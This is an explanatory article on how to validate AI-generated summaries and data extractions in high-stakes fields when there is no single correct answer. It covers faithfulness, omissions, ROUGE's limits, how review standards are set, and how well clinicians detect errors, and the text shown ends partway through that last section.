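# Validating AI-generated summaries and extractions in high-stakes work when no single correct answer exists

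## Why there is no answer key, and what can still be checked

Hospitals, courts, government departments and research teams now use large language models to summarise long records and extract facts from them, such as a contract's start date or the number of patients in a trial. Validating this work means finding out how often the results are wrong in ways that matter, both before people rely on them and while they do. Engineers usually test software by comparing its output with a list of correct answers. Summaries have no such list, because competent people will summarise the same document differently, and all of their summaries may be good.

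Take this invented record of a telephone consultation:

> Mrs Hale, 71, has had a cough for two weeks, with no fever. She is allergic to penicillin. The doctor thinks she may have a chest infection, prescribes doxycycline for five days and asks her to ring back if she becomes short of breath.

Here are three summaries that a colleague might find on the screen when Mrs Hale rings back:

- Summary A: Mrs Hale, 71, has had a cough for two weeks without fever. Possible chest infection. Allergic to penicillin. Doxycycline for five days; to ring back if short of breath.
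- Summary B: Suspected chest infection after a fortnight of coughing in a woman of 71 with penicillin allergy. Five-day course of doxycycline; advised to phone if breathless.
- Summary C: Mrs Hale, 71, has had a cough for two weeks without fever. Examination confirmed a chest infection. Doxycycline for five days; to ring back if short of breath.

A and B share little wording, but either would serve the colleague. C reads as smoothly as A but is dangerous. It describes an examination, although Mrs Hale was only assessed by telephone, and it treats the infection as certain when the doctor thought it only possible. It also omits the allergy, so a colleague who decides to change the antibiotic might choose penicillin.

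The consultation record is the source, meaning the document, record or transcript from which a person or a model makes the output. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports every statement in the output. "Examination confirmed a chest infection" is an unsupported statement, which much of the literature calls a hallucination. Completeness is the degree to which the output contains what its reader needs from the source. An omission is a fact that the source establishes and the output should contain but does not, such as the allergy missing from C. People disagree about what an output should contain. B leaves out the absence of fever, and whether this is an omission depends on who will read the summary and what they will use it for. A reviewer can judge faithfulness from the source and the output alone, but needs a view of what the reader needs to judge completeness.

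### Supported by the source, or true?

A statement in a summary can be true even if the source does not support it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article described the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary correctly added that it was 2016. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable when true, but noted that the field had no consensus on the point. Even for the best of the four systems they tested, annotators judged about nine in ten of the summaries with unsupported content to be false. The distinction between true and supported still applies to today's systems, but that rate does not, because the systems tested were far weaker.

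High-stakes users have a practical reason to prefer the strict rule. A reviewer with the source can check whether it supports a statement, but may have to call the patient to find out whether the statement is true. However, a faithful summary repeats the source's mistakes. If the record lists the wrong allergy, the summary will too, and faithfulness checks won't catch the error.

### Extractions: some fields have one right value

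For some fields, extractions are easier to mark than summaries. *ContractEval* (2025) tests models on commercial contracts using CUAD, an older dataset that supplies the exact passage answering each question. If a contract took effect on August 10, 2007, any other effective date is wrong. But two lawyers asked to identify the same contract's "main obligation" may point to different clauses, each with good reasons.

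Even where experts agree on the answer, it can be worded in different ways, so comparing exact text can understate agreement. In *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026), four models extracted details of brain stimulation from 67 registered trials in Parkinson's disease. For the part of the brain to stimulate, pairs of models produced identical text only 48.6% of the time. Scored by meaning, their agreement was 97.0%, and their accuracy against an expert's answers was 95.5%. Scoring by meaning requires rules for which answers count as equivalent. Under the instructions in *LegalHalluLens* (2026), two contract answers are equivalent only if they match on the parties and their obligations, every amount and date, any exceptions, and whether something is required ("must") or permitted ("may").

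There is often no single correct way to extract a trial's primary outcome, the result that its investigators name as their main test of the treatment. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* used the outcome that a paper called primary or main, or if there was none, the outcome behind the sample-size calculation, or failing that, the first one reported. *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials* treated all of a paper's outcomes as primary if the paper did not single any out. The same extraction from the same paper could therefore be right under one rule and wrong under the other. Vague or inconsistent reporting makes this worse. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that 40% of 282 primary outcomes lacked a stated method or time of measurement, and that 44% of 102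 comparisons between a trial's registry entry and its publication showed a discrepancy.

Human reviewers agree less often about outcome data than about background data. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), two people independently judged whether each value a model had extracted was an error. They agreed on 90% to 96% of background data, depending on the model, but on only 76% to 87% of outcome data. Models do worse on much the same fields. Reviewers of a pipeline for public health evidence, described in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (2025), found at least 90% of its extractions acceptable for study objective, design and setting, compared with 50% to 64% for outcomes, population and time period.

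Even for simple fields, an answer key can contain errors. *Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,020 trial abstracts that two people had coded independently, with a third settling disagreements. A fourth reviewer then rechecked every abstract on which at least four small language models agreed on a different answer. The recheck overturned 3.7% of the labels for whether the trial tested a drug and just under 2% of the sample sizes. These rates are approximate because the models' justifications, which the fourth reviewer could read, may have influenced the recheck, and nobody rechecked the other abstracts. A key with 2% to 4% of its entries wrong is still accurate enough to expose a system that errs 20% of the time, but not to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one.

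### Human-written references depart from their sources

Because summaries have no answer key, evaluators have traditionally had a person write a reference summary, then scored the model's output by how closely it resembles that reference. This method assumes that the reference is faithful and complete.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* while building a benchmark of omissions. They used 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of acted or simulated consultations, PriMock57 (British primary care) and ACI-Bench (American outpatient care). A language model listed every discrepancy between each note and its transcript. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change a patient's management or how a reader understands the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1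 in ACI-Bench. More than half were missing facts. The rest were errors, unsupported statements and tentative statements recorded as certain, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

These figures may be somewhat too high, because a single model did the auditing under a strict rubric and the PriMock57 notes are terse by design, which inflates the count of missing facts. But excluding every missing fact still leaves about 4.8 and 3.0 material discrepancies per note. The same extraction method had also recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had listed for other consultations, which is evidence that it misses little, though not that every discrepancy it reported is real. If even half of them are, a model that records a consultation correctly will lose marks wherever the reference is wrong.

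*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called FairSumEval and applied it to 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. A language model split each discharge summary, which a physician writes when a patient leaves the hospital, into single facts. It did the same for summaries by two other models, then looked for support for each fact in the notes from the same stay.

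| Author of the summaries | Facts | Facts with support in the notes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 33,522 | 6,301 | 18.8% |
| General-purpose model | 10,417 | 6,814 | 65.4% |
| Medical model | 11,900 | 7,560 | 63.5% |

A model that reproduced every supported fact in the physicians' summaries would thus recover less than a fifth of what they contain.

A discharge summary may contain correct information that is missing from earlier notes, because the doctor writing it has talked to the patient and to colleagues and is deciding while writing what should happen next. The first row therefore does not show an 81% error rate for physicians. *VeriFact* (2025), which also uses MIMIC-III, makes the same point about its human-written hospital narratives: the clinician probably had information that the available notes lack. Dua and colleagues searched only notes, without structured laboratory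 results or medication orders, and had to shorten the notes for 86 of the 200 admissions to fit the models' input limit. Truncation does not explain the result, since the physicians' share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the other 114 admissions.

The exact level of support is less certain than the contrast. The checker counted a fact as unsupported if any meaningful detail was missing, and clinicians tested its verdicts on support for only 20 facts, agreeing on 19. Human annotation also found more unsupported content in doctors' summaries. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) reports that two medical experts marked 286 unsupported items in 100 doctor-written patient summaries and 114 in 100 model-written ones. "Unsupported" also means something different for each kind of author, because a physician may have learned the fact at the bedside.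 The models in Dua and colleagues' study had only the notes, so any unsupported fact in their summaries has to be an inference, general medical knowledge or an invention.

Writers outside the clinic also add content that their sources don't support. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of the summary sentences BBC journalists had written for their own articles, though the journalists had meant these sentences to introduce the articles rather than summarize them. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of models to check summaries of cancer research against the original titles and abstracts. Support averaged 61.6% for plain-language summaries by people and 88.9% for scientific summaries by models. The two groups covered different papers, and the human writers had probably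 added explanations for lay readers.

This evidence does not show that people summarise badly. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human references remain more informative and more faithful than model output, so the size and even the direction of the gap between human and model summaries depend on the kind of document. *References Matter* (2025) reports that different people's summaries of the same text vary much more than different models' summaries, particularly in meaning and sentence structure. A model's score therefore depends partly on whose summary is used as the reference.

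### Why word overlap fails

The most common measure of resemblance is ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words or sequences of words. In its simplest form, ROUGE-1, defined among other places in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), one divides the number of shared words by the length of the output (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), then takes the harmonic mean of the two. This comes to

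ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in output + words in reference).

Suppose summary A is the reference for Mrs Hale. The defective summary C has 28 words and shares 25 of them with A's 29, so its word-overlap score is 0.88. The sound summary B has 26 words, shares 10 with A, and scores 0.36. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that such scores ignore synonyms and give connective words the same weight as the few words that carry the meaning.

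On real summaries, Maynez and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.20 between ROUGE scores and human judgements of faithfulness. BERTScore, which compares words by learned similarity of meaning, did no better at 0.19, while a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another reached 0.43. Dua and colleagues tested ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share. It correlated at 0.10 with the general-purpose model's agreement with physicians on supported facts and at 0.49 with its agreement on unsupported ones. A high score in that study therefore mostly reflected overlap with material that the model could not have found in its input. *ReEvalMed* (2025) also found that ROUGE-L is poor at penalising clinically significant errors in medical reports and at tolerating harmless rewording.

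Legal summarization has the same problem. Legal experts rated summaries of court cases for *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), and their ratings did not match the ROUGE ranking, although the comparison covered only five documents and seven algorithms. Even so, about 95% of papers on new legal summarization methods report ROUGE, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025).

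Counting words and relying on a reference are separate faults in an evaluation metric. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (2026), ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.325 with physicians' scores, while GPT-4, comparing the same answers with the same references, reached 0.758. The study tested answers to questions, not summaries, but using a more capable model to compare text with a reference evidently helps, although it can't correct a reference that contains information missing from the source.

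### Checks that do without a reference

People and programs can still check an output for errors against its source. Reference-free metrics compute a score from only the source and the output, such as the probability that the source implies each statement. Maynez and colleagues warn that copying the source's first sentence would get a perfect score on such a measure, so a faithfulness score should be paired with a completeness check. LLM judges are language models prompted to find errors in another system's output or to grade it. In their review, Malin and colleagues found that LLM judges were often the automatic method closest to human judgement. Consistency checks compare repeated outputs from one model, or outputs from several, and treat disagreement as a warning, but they miss errors that all the outputs share. In sampled human review, people check a random sample of outputs against their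 sources to estimate the error rate of the rest.

All of these make mistakes, which a few standard measures describe. An output is defective if it has at least one error serious enough to count under the review standard, the written rule that defines errors for reviewers. Changing that standard changes the count. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries are defective, a prevalence of 5%. A check that flags 40 of the 50 has a sensitivity of 80%, and if it passes 855 of the 950 sound summaries, its specificity is 90%. Of its 135 flags, 95 are false alarms, and it misses 10 defective summaries. If the prevalence were 1%, only 8 of every 107 flags from the same check would be correct. A check that performs well on a test set with many errors can therefore give reviewers mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

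Rare errors also distort agreement between reviewers. Suppose two people each mark 5 of 100 summaries as defective but have only 2 of these in common. They agree on 94 of the 100, yet two people who marked 5 each at random would agree on about 90.5. Chance-corrected agreement removes that baseline. Cohen's kappa, the usual version, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

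which gives (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Young and colleagues supply a real case. Their models agreed 99.3% of the time on whether a trial used brain stimulation, with a kappa of only 0.50, because nearly all the trials did.

When almost every item gets the same rating, kappa becomes unstable, so some researchers prefer Gwet's AC coefficients, which estimate chance agreement differently. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts used one-to-five scales to rate free text that a model had extracted from 20 court judgments. Gwet's AC2 was at least 0.93 on every scale, but on one scale the experts gave the same rating only 64.3% of the time. The study's version of AC2 gives credit for near misses, so the percentage of identical ratings is worth reporting too.

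## Deciding what counts as an error

Before reviewers can count errors, they need a standard that specifies whether to count sentences, claims or whole documents, whether a reasonable inference counts as supported, whether a fact recorded in the wrong section counts as missing, how to grade severity, and whose view prevails when experts disagree. Some of these choices can raise the reported error rate severalfold without any change in the outputs. The measurements come almost entirely from clinical notes, but anyone summarising contracts or tribunal hearings has to make the same choices.

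### Sentences, claims and documents

Summary C of Mrs Hale's telephone consultation has three sentences. One of them, "Examination confirmed a chest infection", is unsupported, so the error rate by sentence is a third. The summary makes about nine single claims, such as her age, the cough and how long it has lasted. The unsupported sentence makes two of these, that someone examined her and that the infection is certain, so the error rate by claim is about 22%. If the unit is the whole document, C counts as defective. Neither the sentence rate nor the claim rate reflects the missing allergy, because both count only what is in the summary.

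The gap between sentence rates and document rates is wide when errors are rare. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 clinical notes, nearly all of them written by GPT-4 from consultation transcripts. The doctors found unsupported content in 191 sentences, or 1.47%. That sounds low, but a clinician who relies on a note wants to know whether there is an error anywhere in it. If errors fell on sentences independently, the chance that a 25-sentence note contained at least one would be

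1 − (1 − 0.0147)^25 ≈ 0.31.

This figure is only an illustration. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, which would raise it to about 35%, but real errors cluster, which would lower it. The study pooled 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Twenty-five notes from one experiment, in which the model listed facts from the transcript before writing, contained 54 of the unsupported statements, more than a quarter of the total.

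Comparing two error rates can also mislead when their denominators differ. Asgari and colleagues report that the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences, while 1.47% of note sentences were unsupported. The first rate is a little over twice the second, but because a transcript has far more sentences than a note, the doctors marked about nine omitted sentences for every unsupported one (about 3.8 and 0.4 per note). They judged 44% of the unsupported sentences to be major errors and only 17% of the omissions, but major omissions still outnumbered major unsupported statements by 286 to 84.

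*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches Asgari and colleagues' per-sentence rate. Unless all the studies used the same unit, the range is weak evidence of how much the models differ.

### Whether inference counts as support

Suppose a contract took effect on 10 August 2007 and ran for two years. If a summary says the contract expired in August 2009, few lawyers would call that an error, even though the date appears nowhere in the contract. Clinical notes contain many such inferences. Doctors put patients' everyday words into medical terms, and they often write down a diagnosis that nobody said aloud.

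Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, tested how much the measured error rate depends on whether paraphrases and clinical inferences count as errors. The team, which works for a vendor of clinical documentation software, had a model write notes from 100 consultation transcripts and an LLM judge check every claim in them under two standards. Under the literal standard, the judge flagged anything that nobody had directly said in the consultation, a mean of 35.2% of claims. Under the other standard, it also accepted claims that paraphrased the transcript or that a trained clinician would reasonably infer from it. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% from human annotators.

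Much of what the literal judge flagged was plainly acceptable. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said he felt sick but had not vomited. The new rule on inference doesn't explain the whole fall, because the second judge could also look up drug names and diagnoses in medical reference sources, and it checked each claim against facts from every part of the consultation. Similar averages also don't show that the judge and the human annotators flagged the same claims.

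The permissive standard also accepts statements that a careful reader might want flagged. In the study's worked example, the judge accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend a referral, although the doctor never mentioned one. A colleague reading that note would think the doctor had planned it. The same note gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentions in the transcript, and a smoking history of 15 pack-years, which follows from 15 years of smoking only if he smoked a pack a day. It seems better to allow some types of inference than to allow or forbid them all. Synonyms and simple arithmetic are safe to accept, but a statement about what someone did, decided or measured should have support in the source.

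### The same notes under strict and lenient review

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the team's study of LLM judges and omissions, provides the best-controlled measurement of how strictness affects an error count. The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes, which turn a recorded or transcribed consultation into a clinical note. PriMock57 and ACI-Bench supplied 102 of the consultations, and the team wrote the other 40. One product wrote each note in two styles, which brought the total to 565 notes.

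A language model read every note twelve times, looking for one known kind of error on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of the 5,898, and a third decided when they disagreed. This panel upheld 618 errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval, 27.0% to 35.6%).

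About a third of the findings (207) were details recorded wrongly in the notes. Another 181 were additions, 143 were omissions and 46 were misplaced or irrelevant text. Automatic sorting could not classify the remaining 41. Two of the three products generated notes of telephone consultations that described physical examinations. One note recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

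The scribes invented some identities and calendar dates, which they might not have done if they had been given patient records. Excluding those findings, 24.8% of notes had at least one finding. Several passes could also report the same mistake, so the number of findings can exceed the number of distinct errors. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, the 618 findings were reduced to about 265. Grouping them by similarity of description gave between 352 and 529. A standard that reports errors per document therefore needs a rule for merging duplicates.

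Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidates, and had the harsher of the two models review the candidates again with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The original, strict instruction was to refute a candidate if doing so was at all defensible or if the model was uncertain. The lenient instruction was to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even for something minor or arguable.

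| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Share of 1,295 | Notes with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher model | Strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model | Strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak | Strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model | Lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction turned 902 rejections into findings and turned none of the findings into rejections. Adding a second model and a tiebreak barely changed the total. Replacing the harsher model with the gentler one doubled the share of notes with a finding, a large effect but much smaller than the instruction's.

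None of these percentages is the true error rate. The candidate percentages are shares of the suspected errors that a model collected, so they describe the reviewer more than the scribes. The note percentages are closer to what a hospital would ask a vendor for, and they range from about a quarter of the notes to nearly all of them. Clinicians who checked small samples upheld almost every finding, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors, which suggests that their standard was closer to the lenient one.

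The strictness of the review also affected which errors looked common. Across the whole census, the strict panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving wrong doses or measured values and 24.6% of those involving fabricated content. A reviewer can settle both kinds by looking at the text. The panel upheld only 6.1% of candidate omissions, which reviewers can judge only by deciding what the note should have contained. Omissions therefore made up 23.1% of the verified findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier audits by human reviewers. Those audits covered other products and consultations, so the review standard may not explain the whole difference.

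The strictness of review also changed how the products compared. The share of candidate errors upheld for the worst product was about 4.5 times that for the best under strict review and 1.2 times under lenient review, and two products swapped places in the ranking. A buyer therefore learns little from comparing two vendors' error rates unless both vendors used the same standard. Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject because they build evaluation tools, but they released both sets of review instructions and all the verdicts for others to check.

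Two results from vendors suggest that the measured error rate depends on what counts as an error. When Vachhani and colleagues accepted reasonable inference, the rate they measured fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. The second result comes from a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who are employees of the vendor whose product they tested. According to Fox and colleagues' report of the preprint's figures, a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2% of the same notes. The reviewer changed as well as the standard, so part of that gap may be errors the clinicians missed.

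### Facts in the wrong section

The strict and lenient reviews disagreed more about text under the wrong heading than about almost anything else. In the sample of 115 notes, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of these candidate errors and the lenient review upheld 88.5%. Whether misplaced text counts as an error also affects omission counts, because a fact in the wrong section is missing from the right one.

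Clinical notes repeat themselves, so annotators often have to decide whether a fact missing from one section but present in another counts as an omission. For their omission benchmark, Fox and colleagues corrected clinicians' notes against the transcripts and then mapped where each fact appeared. Of 1,791 facts, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. In the census, the panel treated a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. A model then re-read 40 of the omission candidates that the panel had rejected and attributed 10 of the rejections (25%) to this rule. That percentage is rough, since a pilot with 15 rejections had found none. Other annotation schemes count a fact as missing unless it appears in the required section.

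Whether a fact in the wrong place should count as an error depends on how people read the document. A nurse who checks only the allergy box before giving a drug will miss an allergy recorded under family history. Someone who reads a two-paragraph summary of a court judgment from start to finish will find the hearing date wherever it appears. A standard can require a specific location for the few facts that readers look for in one place, and accept the rest anywhere.

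### Grading severity

The severity rule determines which errors make an output defective. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Of their 191 unsupported sentences, 84 were major, so counting only major errors would cut the error rate from 1.47% to 0.65% of sentences.

Labels such as "major" are not enough to make graders agree. While building the omission benchmark, Fox and colleagues had language models grade how much it would matter if a note lost a particular fact. Without a written rubric, two models agreed with a kappa of 0.18, barely better than chance. With one, two models reached 0.66. The rubric has three grades:

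- critical, for an error that would plausibly change clinical action or safety;
- supporting, for one that makes the record worse without changing what happens next;
- peripheral, for one with no plausible consequence.

Each grade refers to what would happen to the patient, which probably gives graders something more definite to agree on than importance in general.

The rubric cannot be credited with the whole improvement, because the graders and the items changed along with the instructions. The two models that worked without it were successive versions from one developer and graded 171 items, while the two that used it came from different developers and graded 683. All the graders were also language models, and two models can agree with each other while both differ from clinicians. However, when two clinicians regraded small samples from the census, their grades were never more than one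 step from those given under the rubric. The rubric also made the models grade more severely, so adopting one is likely to change the defect rate as well as the agreement between graders.

The same errors can also receive different severity ratings depending on the question asked. The census included 44 findings in which a scribe had turned a phrase such as "yesterday" into a specific calendar date. A model asked to rate the importance of these findings rated 2 of them high, but 12 were critical when graded against the rubric.

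People can reach similar agreement when they decide in advance what a document must contain. In *TN-Eval* (2025), a study of behavioural therapy notes, five experts rated how important it was for a note to include each item on a list, from mandatory to optional on a five-level scale. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They rated types of content, which is probably easier than rating omissions from particular notes. A team can also do this before it has any outputs to review.

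### Who decides when experts disagree

Asgari and colleagues had two doctors review each note and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settle their differences. This arrangement is common and reasonable, but there are others, and the choice can greatly change the number of errors counted. Of the 5,898 candidates in the scribe census, both models upheld 423 and only one upheld another 812. Requiring both votes would have produced 423 findings, while requiring only one would have produced 1,235. A third model broke the ties, which produced the published count of 618. A team should therefore choose its rule before it sees the votes.

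All of these rules give each item a single label. That is appropriate when one reviewer has made a mistake, such as overlooking a line in the source, but less so when both have read everything carefully and the standard allows either answer. One example is the absence of fever, which summary B leaves out, where even a single clinician might think both answers reasonable.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating. Most rating forms use forced choice, where the rater must pick one option. The alternative is to collect every option the rater considers reasonable, called a response set. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can work out the response sets from the forced choices, even if the raters never make a mistake. The exception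 is a form with a separate option for each possible set, such as "yes", "no" and "either is reasonable".

The lost information matters when a team uses human labels to choose an LLM judge. Suppose a team tests two judges, X and Y, on 100 summaries, asking whether each summary omits something the reader needs. Clinicians all consider 60 complete and 10 incomplete. They think either answer is reasonable for the other 30, but mark them complete when the form allows only one answer.

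| Clinicians' view | Summaries | Forced label | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60 | Complete | Passes all 60 | Passes all 60 |
| Incomplete | 10 | Incomplete | Flags 4 | Flags all 10 |
| Either is reasonable | 30 | Complete | Passes all 30 | Flags all 30 |
| Agreement with the forced labels | | | 94% | 70% |
| Agreement with any acceptable label | | | 94% | 100% |

Forced labels make X look much better than Y, although X misses six of the ten summaries that every clinician considers incomplete, and Y loses marks only for giving the other reasonable answer. Reviewing Y's 30 extra flags would take time that the team may decide it can't spare, but it can now make that decision knowing what X misses. Using response sets also changes the estimated share of defective summaries from 10% to a range of 10% to 40%, depending on how the standard treats the disputed cases.

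No one in this line of work has yet shown the effect on summaries. Guerdan and colleagues used simulated raters and a case study in which five commercial models judged toxic online comments.

The dataset contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who had not marked a comment as toxic would have accepted that label as reasonable. When they assumed 30%, the judge chosen by ordinary agreement made the same decision as the human raters on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best judge. When they assumed 20% or less, choosing by ordinary agreement identified the best judge, while choosing by one of the measures based on response sets led to a far worse one. Collecting every acceptable rating keeps information that forced choice loses, but the team still has to score judges in a way that fits how it will use them.

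Collecting fuller ratings need not take more work. In the simulations, one rating per item on a form with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form with an incomplete set.

### A specimen review standard

The standard below is an invented example for short summaries of telephone consultations, written for a colleague who takes the patient's next call. A team would need to try it on real summaries and revise any rules that reviewers interpret differently.

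1. Check the summary against the consultation record and nothing else. Assume that the colleague will read the whole summary but will not open the record.
2. Accept synonyms, brand names for generic drugs and simple arithmetic. Do not accept an examination, test result, diagnosis, prescription or plan unless the record states it. Treat a possibility written as a fact as unsupported.
3. Expect every summary to give the main problem and its duration, the suspected or confirmed diagnosis, any allergies, any drug prescribed and for how long, and the advice on when to ring back. Count any other missing fact as an omission only if the colleague might act differently without it.
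4. Accept a fact anywhere in the summary. If there is a heading for allergies or medicines, however, those facts must appear under it.
5. Treat problems that a single correction would fix as one error.
6. Grade an error as critical if it could plausibly change what the colleague does or put the patient at risk, as supporting if it only makes the record worse, and as peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. A summary is defective if it contains at least one critical error.
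7. For each possible error, choose "error", "not an error" or "either is reasonable".
8. Two clinicians review each summary separately. A third settles any item on which they differ, and may also choose "either is reasonable". Keep all the original ratings.
9. Report the share of summaries that are defective, once without the items that remain at "either is reasonable" and once with them.

Summary A passes. Summary B omits only that the patient had no fever, which is not on the list in rule 3, so the reviewers have to ask whether the colleague might act differently without that information. If they settle on "either is reasonable" and grade the omission as critical, B counts as sound in the lower of the two reported rates and as defective in the higher. Summary C counts as defective in both rates because it has two critical errors, the missing allergy and the sentence about the examination.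 That sentence counts as one error under rule 5, because replacing it with "Possible chest infection" would remove both the invented examination and the false certainty.

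## How reliably human reviewers find errors

A review standard defines what counts as an error, but reviewers still have to notice the errors. Developers score automated checks against human labels, and human review is usually the last safeguard before someone acts on a summary. British regulators do not treat a tool that summarises consultations for a clinician to review as a medical device. Fox and colleagues point out in their census of AI scribes that this decision depends on the clinician's review.

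Reviewers need to judge individual statements and to find errors in a whole summary, and someone can be good at the first task and poor at the second. A colleague who sees only the sentence "Examination confirmed a chest infection" just has to decide whether Mrs Hale's record supports it. If she is given all of summary C and asked whether it is safe to file, she must pick out that sentence herself and also notice that the allergy is missing.

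### Agreeing on whether something is an error

Clinicians disagreed about the quality of notes before language models began writing them. In a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues, two raters scored each of 220 emergency department notes on the PDQI-9, a standard scale of note quality. Fox and colleagues report that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.07, so one rater's score was almost no help in predicting the other's.

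Reviewers can also disagree when asked about one suspected error at a time. In a 2026 study separate from their preprint on error rates, Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether errors flagged by an automated judge were genuine. The clinicians' agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.24. If they accepted half the flags overall, two of them would have agreed on about 62% of flags, compared with 50% by guessing. Physicians in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) agreed about as poorly on whether an error was present, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26, although they were judging patient care rather than summaries.

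Raters agree much more on some tasks. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 known mistakes. Raters decided whether each mistake had reached the notes written by each of two commercial AI scribes, and they agreed on 39 of the 40 cases. The mistake had reached the notes in about 23 cases, so chance agreement would be roughly 51% and kappa about 0.95. The raters knew what the speaker had said and which mistake to look for, and they did not have to decide whether it mattered.

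Two clinicians labeled the same 46 documents for *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system that highlights likely errors in medical summaries. The paper reports their agreement as F1, which treats one clinician's labels as correct and combines the share of those labels that the second clinician also gave with the share of the second clinician's labels that matched the first's. A perfect match scores 1. F1 was between 0.91 and 0.97 when the clinicians judged whether the summary covered a given source sentence. It fell to 0.85 for hospital summaries and 0.72 for consultation notes when they judged whether a sentence was both important and missing from the summary.

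The clinicians' agreement scores were 0.98 to 0.99 on whether the source supported a summary sentence. These scores mostly reflect agreement on supported sentences, which were nearly all of them. Two people who each accepted 95% of sentences at random would score 0.95. The clinicians agreed less on the few unsupported sentences.

Experts seem to agree when the question names a fact they can check, and to disagree when they have to weigh the fact's importance or judge a whole document. Similarly, reviewers extracting data from trials agree more often about background details than about outcomes. A team can therefore get more consistent labels by asking reviewers about single facts.

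### Finding errors unaided

Planted errors give the clearest measure of detection because the experimenter knows what there is to find. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues' study of LLM judges, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and a similar share of the omissions.

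Reported figures are higher for some other tasks. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of omissions, with individuals ranging from 42% to 92%. Those omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the text alone, whereas nothing in summary C suggests that an allergy is missing. On MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that each contain one error or none, two physicians classified 81% and 69% of texts correctly. These percentages include error-free texts that the physicians correctly passed, so they are not the share of errors caught.

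The *CARE* team also ran a trial on real omissions. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, with the source open beside the summary. They highlighted important source content that the summary lacked, then edited the summary. For about half the reviews, chosen at random, they also saw the system's flags for possible omissions and unsupported sentences.

| Clinician | Omissions found without flags | Omissions found with flags on screen | Found by the clinician or flagged |
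|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 71% | 84% |
| Second | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| Third | 20% | 33% | 68% |
| Mean over all reviews | 50.4% | 60.3% | 79.0% |

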